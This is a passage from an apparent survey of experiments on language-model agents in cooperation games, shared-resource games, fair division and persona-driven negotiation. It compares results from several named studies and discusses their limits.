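The next table shows how often some of the newer models cooperated after each kind of move by the opponent, and in the tenth and last round.

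| Model | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) | Last round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | under 3 |

The later Claude models seem to lack Claude 3 Haiku's readiness to forgive. Part of the drop may come from the opponents, which included programs that always defect and that no player should forgive. Affonso calls the Claude models strict reciprocators and the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, but their forgiveness rates, 4.1 and 2.8 per cent, are close. They differed far more in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible. The two Gemini models always defected, while the Claude models mostly kept cooperating.

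Affonso's overall cooperation rates range from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but they aren't strictly comparable between the nine larger models and the 16 smaller ones. The larger models played only against fixed programs, and only once in each combination of game and opponent, while the smaller ones also played each other. A model that returns cooperation for cooperation will cooperate less against opponents that defect, so its overall rate depends partly on which opponents it faced. The same problem affects the 30-point gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models and its larger ones, which were in different groups. It matters much less for GPT-5 Nano, which defected even against opponents that had just cooperated.

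### Strategies written in advance

A model can also write down its whole strategy before play begins. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked models to describe a strategy in words and then turned each description into a program. Anyone can inspect these programs before using them, and they take almost no compute to run, so hundreds can play at once. The prompt asked for either a selfish or a collective strategy, using those words or synonyms, so the results show how each model interprets that instruction.

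One of the games was a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. The others were a shared-resource game and a collective-risk game. In the public goods game, each player has 1 point per round to keep or contribute. Contributions are doubled and divided equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. In a group of four, each point contributed returns half a point to every player, including the contributor. Everyone gets 2 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but each player does better by keeping its own point.

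In a revised version of the study, Willis and colleagues compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini by running every strategy against all possible histories of three opponents over seven rounds. Gemini's strategies cooperated less than the other models' when the user had asked for collective strategies, but more when the user had asked for selfish ones. Its selfish strategies were also far more likely than the other models' to contribute in the first round.

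Both results fit the simpler description that the instruction changed Gemini's behaviour less. On a standardised measure, the distance between its selfish and collective strategies was typically little more than half that for the other two models. When the prompt used the word "collective" itself, Gemini's strategies were almost as close to its selfish ones as to its other collective ones.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found a similar reluctance in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3.1 Pro's supposedly aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 41 per cent of the time, while those of GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash's strategies did so only 8 per cent of the time, so not all Google models share this tendency.

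Willis and colleagues published the code of the program closest to the average for each model and instruction. All three selfish programs defect in the first round and contribute only after seeing others contribute, so a group of copies of the same program never starts cooperating. The programs also differ in how they retaliate. GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish program stops contributing for good after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others contributed. Claude's collective program still contributes a quarter of the time when nobody else does.

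Nearly all the selfish strategies defected in the last round, but among the collective strategies only Gemini's showed a strong tendency to do so. Affonso found the same tendency in larger Gemini models that chose their moves one at a time. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's earlier tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash reacted sharply when the game had a high chance of ending. Close attention to when a game will end is the best-supported habit of Google's models in repeated games, because it appears in three quite different experiments.

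### What happened when strategies competed

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could each choose a model and an instruction. In the February version, users had six models to choose from, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and the self-serving instruction was "exploitative". After each user's program had played several games, the 64 most successful users kept their choices. The others mostly copied successful users, with a 10 per cent chance of a random change. In the public goods game, exploitative Claude was the most common choice at the end in all 100 simulations. The final population achieved only 20 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation with groups of four, and 12 per cent with groups of 64.

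The revised version gave a different winner. The figures below come from a test in which each program played 16 games per generation. Willis and colleagues report similar main results with fewer games.

| Public goods game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 (% of users) | 26 | 6 |
| Selfish Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (% of users) | 26 | 17 |
| Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini (% of users) | 8 | 66 |
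| All collective strategies (% of users) | 40 | 10 |
| Share of possible gain achieved (%) | 63 | 4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's self-serving strategies won every time in the first version, but accounted for 6 per cent of users in the larger groups in the second. The rivals and the wording of the instruction both differed between the versions, so a model's success in one such population is weak evidence of how it would do in another.

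Group size had a clearer effect, mostly because a player's return on each point contributed shrinks as the group grows. In a group of 64, a player who contributes 1 point gets back only about 0.03 points. Retaliation also works badly, since a player who stops contributing hurts everyone, including those who cooperated.

In smaller games, competition often favoured cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models choose moves directly in four dilemmas with two or three players. In one-off games, all but the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. In repeated games, the models achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. This rose to 99 per cent after a simulation in which users moved to the more successful models. Zúñiga Bolívar found a similar pattern in two-player games. He started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players,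 so an attitude with no advantage would take over in a third of runs. Aggressive players took over in only 2 to 27 per cent, depending on the model and prompt.

Mistakes made aggression more successful. When Zúñiga Bolívar gave every move a 10 per cent chance of flipping, aggressive players took over more often in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, doing so in 14 to 40 per cent of runs. This fits the Tit for Tat example, since accidental defections set off retaliation between players who would otherwise cooperate. Real supplier relationships have many such accidents, including unintended late deliveries.

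### Whether models recite famous strategies

Language models' training data includes a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, and the models may be repeating strategies from it. A memorised strategy would still count as a behavioural style, but the models might not show it in a business setting that doesn't resemble the textbook game.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue on three grounds that the models were not reciting memorised strategies, but these grounds don't rule it out. The models faced a combination of random players, uncertain endings and other language models that no published tournament had used. They also played differently from each other, although they had presumably been trained on the same literature, and their written reasons changed with the opponent. However, Tit for Tat needs only the opponent's last move, so a model can apply it to an opponent that nobody has written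 about. Two models could also have learned different things from the same literature.

In the tournament where matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash once cooperated after miscalculating the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.3. Payne and Alloui-Cros take the mistake as evidence that the written reasoning drives the move, which is plausible. But in the same passage, the model recommended Tit for Tat by name and cited its record in repeated games, so it was reasoning with a remembered strategy.

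Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters and shuffled their order. This prevents a model from favouring a move because its name sounds friendlier, but the game is still recognisable. The payoffs were the standard ones, and a model choosing between J and F wrote about mutual defections and the dominant strategy. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) disguises the game slightly better, using colours for the moves and a top payoff of 4 instead of 5.

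Willis and colleagues named the game in their prompt. In the February version, they also tested a differently worded prompt. The strategies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini changed little, while DeepSeek R1's changed noticeably. The new prompt also named the game, so the test measured sensitivity to wording rather than recognition of the game. The code shows some recall, since Gemini's typical selfish program is described there as inspired by Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, another classic strategy.

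Zúñiga Bolívar's control is the strongest. In one condition, the model wrote a strategy for a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, without game theory terms, then translated it into the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often aggressive players took over, starting from equal numbers and without random mistakes.

| Model | Game theory terms (%) | Disguised as a real situation (%) |
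|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 24 |

Aggression did better for all four models when the game was disguised, and the order of the models changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked the same as Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini in the textbook version but had the highest figure in the disguised one. Aggressive players still won less often than chance would predict, so the advantage of cooperation doesn't depend entirely on recognising the game, though the differences between models depend on it more. Memorisation is not the only possible cause, because a trade story may itself call for tougher behaviour and each model had only one set of 25 strategies per attitude.

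Results from Tewolde and colleagues' less familiar games suggest the same thing. Their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers suspect may be because it is simple or so common in training data. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a price and gains by slightly undercutting the other. GPT-5.2 often undercut in the first round, even when it had been told it would probably meet the same opponent again.

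## Sharing a common resource and dividing goods among others

Free-riding in a public goods game hurts the group only in that round, but overfishing also reduces future catches because the fish caught can't breed. A language model may be one of the users of a shared resource like a fishery, deciding how much to take out or put in, in which case anything it leaves for others reduces its own share. Or it may divide goods among other people and have no stake of its own. A model that shares well as a user may still divide badly for others.

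### Fishing until the lake is empty

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of models as users of a shared resource. In its fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other versions, about grazing and river pollution, use the same arithmetic.

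The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If each fisher takes 12 tons a month instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 40 in the first month and recovers only to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20 tons, which double to 40, and the group empties the lake in the third month. Each fisher has then caught 32 tons in total, but could have caught 120 over a year by taking 10 a month.

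Most of the models, which date from 2023 and 2024, did even worse and usually exhausted the resource in the first month. GPT-4o kept it going for twelve months in 8 of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6, results too close to rank the three. The gap between these three and the rest seems to reflect competence more than style, since Piatti and colleagues trace most collapses to models that didn't work out the long-term effects of their catch. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last significantly longer.

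Even the successful groups were easily disrupted. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the resource survived in only 5 of 15 runs.

### Reasoning models as free-riders

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that better reasoning made models less cooperative in a public goods game, the opposite of what the lake results suggest. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to put into that group's pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. In one of the groups, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

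Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment (18.3), and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 5.4 on average, and 5 or fewer in 69 per cent of cases. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning often leads models to choices that are individually rational but bad for the group. But o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although they ran the high setting only once. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the low contributions may reflect one company's training. The prompt also didn't tell the players what to aim for, so o1-mini may have assumed that its own payoff was the goal.

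To enforce cooperation, every model rewarded other players more often than it punished them, whereas people did the opposite. A reward only moves a token from one player to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens. O3-mini at high effort punished almost as often as it rewarded, which probably explains why it earned less than o1-mini despite contributing more than twice as much.

### Draining an energy reserve

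A group can exhaust a resource because its members are selfish, or because they fail to act on an interest they share. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four agents, all copies of the same model, each managed one user's electricity, with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. They could store their surplus, put it into a shared reserve, cut their own demand or draw on the reserve. Each agent had instructions to keep its own user supplied, with a warning that heavy use could reduce what the reserve could supply later. The agents could not talk or see what the others had done.

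The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh). With *S* kWh in it, it refills each round by

*rS*(1 − *S*/60)

The refill is largest when the reserve is half full, at 15*r* kWh. Together the users need 11 kWh a round from the reserve. The researchers changed only *r*, so that the largest refill was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. At 9.17 kWh, each user would have to cut its night-time demand by only about 5 per cent to keep the reserve half full.

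GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when the refill could cover demand and depleted it when the refill could not. At 9.17 kWh, 29 of the 30 runs nearly emptied the reserve within 24 rounds. The agents kept their users supplied early on but left them short later.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what purely self-interested users would do. If such users value each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's, they preserve the reserve because they will need it themselves, but at 90 per cent they drain it. The table compares these calculated results with those of the models. Each figure is the reserve's average shortfall below its half-full level, where 0 means that it never fell below half and 1 would mean that it was always empty.

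| | Largest refill 10 kWh | Largest refill 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested users, 95 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested users, 90 per cent | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion, since patient selfish users would have avoided it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call it a coordination failure, but they accept that limited planning or a poor grasp of how the reserve refills would look the same. The agents may also have been planning sensibly for a short run, since they didn't know how long it would last. A weight of 90 per cent is right for a user who thinks that each round has a one in ten chance of being the last, which means ten rounds on average.

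The models differed in degree. Gemini requested the most energy in the first half of the run but emptied the reserve later than Grok did, so it must also have put more back. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's figure from 0.46 to 0.10 and made no clear difference to the other two. This is another reason to doubt that reasoning itself makes models worse at sharing.

The agents' limited information about each other may also have mattered. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro bid for network capacity, with a prompt that explained how low bids would benefit everyone. The copies came close to the best joint result when they could see each other's bids, but not in larger groups where they could see only the total. Because the prompt coached them to cooperate, these results aren't evidence of how Gemini behaves without coaching.

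### The collective-risk game

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested what happens when different companies' models share a resource, which fishing and energy groups made up of one model can't show. They used a game that earlier researchers designed to study climate negotiations.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, and then everyone sees all the payments. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

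An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. Each player keeps 20 units for certain if everyone contributes this share, and 40(1 − *p*) on average if nobody contributes. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when the risk *p* is above 50 per cent. People playing this game reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

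The next table shows results for groups of six copies of the same model. Each model played 110 games, with risks from 0 to 100 per cent. The best possible average payoff is 25.5.

| Model | Average payment at zero risk | Players who paid 2 in every round (%) | Games that reached the target (%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 17 | 98 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 99.7 | 100 | 20.0 |
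| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 72 | 70 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4 | 2 | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 2 | 100 | 5.0 |

A model can reach the target without playing well. Gemini and Grok both reached it every time, but Grok contributed nearly everything it had. Qwen contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and then almost always nothing in the last, so its groups usually fell just short of the target.

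All the models except Grok, whose payments varied for other reasons, paid nearly the same amount at every risk above zero. Four of the models also paid at zero risk, when the payment helped nobody. Caution can't explain this, though it might lead a very cautious player to pay 20 units to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing everything.

Arithmetic errors don't explain all of the models' poor choices. When asked separately, Claude and Gemini almost always correctly identified whether paying or not paying had the higher average payoff. Their answers changed with the risk, but their payments did not. Qwen always answered that not paying was better, but it still paid.

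This is partly because the prompt said that the group "must" reach the target but never stated the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid about 20 units at a risk of 10 per cent. Under this wording, only Luna responded to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 units at 10 per cent and 20.1 at 90 per cent.

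Some of these behaviours depended heavily on the wording. Deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split nearly doubled Qwen's average payment, and its groups then reached the target every time. One rewording cut Grok's average payment from 35 units to 21. Gemini paid about 20 in both cases.

### How the models responded to partners

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the group can't reach the target, since the model can add only 40 units. If the partners each contribute 4 units every round, they reach it in six rounds without the model. In both cases the model does best by contributing nothing. The table shows each model's average contribution.

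| Model | Partners pay 0 | Partners pay 2 | Partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

No model paid nothing in any of these games, but some early payments were reasonable, because the models didn't know that their partners were following a script. Payments made after the outcome was certain are harder to defend. Claude, Gemini and Luna made almost none. Qwen wasted 8 to 12 units per game in this way and Grok 11 to 16. (The prompt listed the payments but not their total, so some of the waste may come from bad addition.)

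The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Claude, Gemini and Luna did adapt to their partners, if crudely, but they mostly ignored the size of the risk.

### Mixed groups

Finally, Huynh and colleagues tested every pair of models in mixed groups of six, with one model taking one to five of the seats and the other taking the rest. The table below shows the percentage of games in which the pool reached 120. Each percentage is based on 30 games, ten at each of three risks (10, 50 and 90 per cent), except in the last column, which combines all 150 games for the pair.

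| First model and second model | 1 seat for the first | 2 seats | 3 seats | 4 seats | 5 seats | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude and Luna | 53 | 60 | 73 | 83 | 97 | 73 |
| Claude and Qwen | 23 | 70 | 77 | 93 | 100 | 73 |
| Claude and Grok | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini and Luna | 90 | 87 | 93 | 87 | 100 | 91 |
| Gemini and Qwen | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 37 | 9 |
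| Gemini and Grok | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Luna and Qwen | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 30 | 10 |
| Luna and Grok | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 95 |
| Qwen and Grok | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 83 | 93 |

Gemini never missed the target with its own copies, but with Qwen it reached the target in 13 of 150 games, because Qwen usually didn't pay in the last round. If five Gemini players and one Qwen player each pay 2 for nine rounds, the pool stands at 108, and all six have to pay 2 more to reach the target of 120. The Gemini players pay but Qwen usually doesn't, which leaves the pool at 118. When the pool stood at exactly 108 before the last round, Qwen paid nothing in 92 per cent of its decisions and Gemini paid nothing in 0.1 per cent.

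Skipping the last payment also hurts Qwen itself. When the group needs that payment and the risk of loss is 90 per cent, Qwen gives up a certain 20 units for a one in ten chance of keeping 22. In groups of its own copies, Qwen skipped the last payment as often when the group needed the money as when it didn't, so the habit seems to depend on the round number. A strategic fingerprint would not show this habit, because it records only responses to the previous round.

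Claude's groups survived the same partner because Claude tends to contribute slightly more than necessary. Five Claude players contribute about 21 each, or 105 in total, so the group still reaches 123 if the Qwen player stops at 18. Grok leaves an even larger margin. Groups of five Qwen players and one Grok player reached the target in 25 of 30 games, compared with 7 when the sixth player was Claude and none when it was Gemini.

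Generous partners don't always help a group reach its target, because other players may contribute less in response. Groups of five Luna players and one Grok player reached the target in 77 per cent of games, compared with 78 per cent for groups of six Luna players at the same risks. A single Luna player grouped with five Grok players contributed only 10.5 units.

Everyone in a group faces the same catastrophe, so players who contribute less end up with more on average. In the games they shared, Grok's players earned 14.5 units less than Luna's. Grok's generosity is therefore a poor deal for its principal, even though the group nearly always succeeds.

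Gemini could have protected itself much more cheaply. With one Qwen player in the group, a single extra payment of 2 units from any of the five Gemini players would usually have been enough. But Gemini had no information that would have predicted the problem, because Qwen behaved like the other players until the last round and each game began without any record of earlier ones. A principal who knows how Qwen behaves in the last round could tell their own agent to pay a little extra early. The principal would need to check that Qwen still behaves this way, since all the mixed games used the original prompt and Qwen behaved very differently without the hints about an equal split.

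Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens when users switch to models that earn more. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen became the most common model, and at a risk of 90 per cent, the group reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, which formed random groups of six, Gemini took over at risks of 50 and 90 per cent, and groups reached the target every time. A Qwen player usually earns slightly more than the Gemini players in its own group, but in a larger population some Gemini players are in groups without Qwen, and those groups do much better.

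### Dividing goods among other people

A model that divides goods among other people has nothing to gain, so its choices depend on which idea of fairness it applies. For example, suppose a model has to give a piano and a bicycle to Ann and Ben. The piano is worth $90 to Ann and $30 to Ben, and the bicycle is worth $50 to Ann and $40 to Ben. Common principles lead to different answers:

- **Total benefit:** Ann gets both, for a total of $140, and Ben gets nothing.
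- **Equality:** Ann gets the bicycle and Ben the piano. Their gains of $50 and $30 are as close as possible, but both would rather swap.
- **Helping the worst-off:** Ann gets the piano and Ben the bicycle. Ben, who gains less, then has $40, the most that the person with less can get. Philosophers call this the maximin principle and associate it with John Rawls.
- **Absence of envy:** The answer here is also to give Ann the piano and Ben the bicycle, because neither would prefer what the other has.

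Money can reduce these conflicts. If the model also has $50 to hand out, it can give Ann the piano and Ben the bicycle and all the cash, so that each gets a share they value at $90. This still isn't fair by every standard, because Ann would now envy Ben, whose bicycle and $50 are worth $100 to her.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested several models against such principles and compared their answers with people's preferences. The models' divisions didn't match those preferences. They also failed to use money to reduce inequality, as the step that brings Ann and Ben level does.

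Some models behaved very differently when they chose from a list of possible divisions instead of producing their own. A model that would never have produced a division giving Ben all the cash can still recognise it as a good answer when it is on a list. A bad division may therefore come from a failure to find a better one, much as a bad deal in a negotiation may come from a miscalculation. This makes it risky to infer from a model's own divisions that it favours equality, total benefit, need or absence of envy. The same model might appear to favour a different principle when given a list, so these results don't justify calling one company's models egalitarian and another's utilitarian.

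## Assigned personalities and user instructions

If rewording a task can change how a model divides goods, a user may be able to change how it bargains by telling it to be tough or kind. Researchers have tested this with assigned personas and with instructions written by users. In some experiments the instructions largely determined the result, but in a live marketplace, telling agents to be aggressive made no detectable difference.

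### How researchers assign a persona

Many persona prompts draw on the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) used seven pairs of opposite adjectives for each trait, such as cold and warm, with a nine-step scale of intensity. To make an agent disagreeable, they told it that it was very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish and so on. They put this text before the agent's other instructions and didn't change the model itself.

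In an early test, Huang and Hadfi (2024) gave agents Big Five profiles in 1,500 simulated negotiations and found that more agreeable agents conceded more. The result shows that a persona can affect offers as well as tone, but it isn't very surprising, since telling a model to be cooperative comes close to telling it to concede.

### Competitive and altruistic personas

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, measured the effect of personas on price in 1,737 bargaining games with six models. As in Bianchi and colleagues' game, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer would pay up to 60. A price above 50 counted as a win for the seller and a price below 50 as a win for the buyer.

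| Persona | Wins as seller (%) | Average price as seller | Wins as buyer (%) | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65 | 56.0 | 63 | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 64 | 55.1 | 62 | 47.0 |
| Selfish | 51 | 51.6 | 55 | 49.0 |
| Desperate | 44 | 47.5 | 61 | 46.7 |
| None | 33 | 47.5 | 48 | 51.0 |
| Cooperative | 16 | 43.9 | 42 | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 15 | 43.6 | 44 | 52.3 |

These effects are large relative to the 20 units of surplus between the limits. At the average prices, a seller with no persona kept 38 per cent of the surplus, a competitive seller 80 per cent and an altruistic seller 18 per cent.

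However, the personas included bargaining instructions as well as personality traits. One competitive prompt told the agent to push aggressively and spend as little as possible. In a published example, the desperate seller's prompt told it to beg so that it could spend less, which makes sense only for a buyer. This may be why desperation helped buyers but didn't raise the average price for sellers.

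The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of persona. Average selling prices varied by 12 units across personas and 15 across models, and average buying prices varied by 6 units across each. The models differed partly because some were less competent. Gemini 1.5 Flash made some sales above 50 but averaged only 40.1, so it must have made others below its cost.

Tough bargaining also carried little risk here, because at most 5.5 per cent of games ended without a deal. A competitive persona seems less useful when the other side is likely to walk away.

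### Why the effect depends on the task

Keluskar and colleagues tested the same personas in three kinds of task: three agents writing software together, five agents developing research ideas, and a buyer and a seller haggling over a consumer product. In the main experiment, every agent in a group had the same persona. The table shows how results changed when all the agents were made disagreeable. The coding and research figures are the number of milestones reached, as judged by a language model.

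| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Negotiations ending in a deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31 → 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37 → 1 |
| Grok 3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18 → 0 |

(Keluskar and colleagues also give 40 per cent as Claude's normal rate of agreement. The collapse is the same either way.)

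They attribute the pattern to what each task produces. Code has to follow the rules of a programming language even when the agents writing it get along badly, so hostile discussion does limited damage, whereas a research proposal has no such constraint. In bargaining, the result depends directly on an agent's willingness to accept an offer, which disagreeableness reduces.

This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing only how structured the output was. The coding results come from only five tasks. Scores fell by 13 to 24 per cent for three of the four models, so the effect on coding looks smaller rather than absent. The explanation also doesn't account for Claude, whose research didn't suffer.

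In one of two control experiments on the bargaining persona, the prompt used milder words, describing the agent as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus. GPT-4o then reached a deal in 16 per cent of negotiations, compared with 37 per cent normally and 1 per cent with the harsh adjectives. Claude reached a deal in 10 per cent and DeepSeek in 7 per cent. The harsh wording therefore accounts for only part of the drop in deals.

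The other control tested whether disagreeable agents were simply refusing to deal. Its agents had instructions to keep making offers but never accept one. Disagreeable agents hardly ever closed a deal, but they were still bargaining. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved away from their opening offer in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 63 per cent for agents told never to accept. For Claude, the figures were 36 and 0 per cent.

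Giving both sides an agreeable persona raised the rate of agreement from 37 to 71 per cent for GPT-4o and from 31 to 60 per cent for Claude. These figures don't show whether a principal would gain by making only its own agent agreeable.

Keluskar and colleagues also tried placing one disagreeable agent in an otherwise normal team. A GPT-4o research team reached 9.7 milestones when the disagreeable agent came first in the order and 4.2 when it came second. They suggest using such an agent only as a lead critic. The evidence for this is thin, because a Grok 3 coding team did worse with one disagreeable agent in second place (7.1) than when every agent was disagreeable (10.9).

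### The MIT competition

A principal can choose the negotiating style of only its own agent, and the MIT AI Negotiation Competition is the largest test of how much that choice matters. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. In each round, every agent faced every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. The scoring covered value claimed, value created, the impression left on the other side and the number of messages needed.

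All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Vaccaro and colleagues prefaced each entry with an instruction to act as if the model had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice. In pilot tests, agents followed the advice more closely with this instruction. The design therefore maximised the prompts' influence relative to that of the model's own style.

To measure manner, GPT-4.5 gave each prompt two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much it emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and one for dominance (assertiveness and pursuit of one's own interests). A prompt can score high on both. One of the researchers independently scored a fifth of the prompts, and agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect.

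Vaccaro and colleagues then estimated how results varied with the two scores:

*result* = *a* + *b* × *warmth* + *c* × *dominance*

For the rental contract, *b* is 4.52, so an agent whose warmth score is 50 higher would earn about 226 more points per negotiation. The next table gives the same calculation for each negotiation in the final, first for all attempts and then only for those that ended in deals.

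| | Rental contract | Job terms | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result for one side | 1,900 points | 1,634 points | $27.64 |
| Warmth 50 higher, all attempts | +226 | +112 | +$3 |
| Dominance 50 higher, all attempts | −17* | +26* | +$3 |
| Warmth 50 higher, deals only | −90 | −33 | −$1* |
| Dominance 50 higher, deals only | +10* | +28 | +$4 |

*Could easily be due to chance.

Warm agents got slightly worse terms in their deals but earned more overall because they closed more of them. In the rental case, the two sides received 1,000 points in total if they failed to agree and almost 5,500 if they made a deal. The agent with the higher warmth score would raise the average total by 522 points, equivalent to about 12 more deals per 100 attempts. Warmth had no clear effect on the value created within a deal, so the higher total came from avoiding failed negotiations.

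Dominance had no clear effect on the number of deals. It helped agents claim more in the chair and job deals but slightly reduced the value created in the deals with several issues. This fits Jeon and colleagues' result, since hard bargaining improved the terms in both experiments. But about a third of negotiations in the MIT final failed, so an agent that could keep the other side talking had much more to gain.

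One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use whatever it learned to get as much as it could. It did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it.

### How far the competition's results extend

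Warm prompts earned more in the first round, but the entrants chose how warm to make their prompts, so warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. Even so, among the 157 people who entered both rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant in the final.

The choice of model may matter more. GPT-4o-mini also missed many possible deals in TERMS-Bench, while the newer models closed nearly all of theirs. With a newer model, a warm prompt would have few failed deals to prevent, but it might still lead to worse terms. This is only a prediction, based on two different experiments. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a suggestion from Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly.

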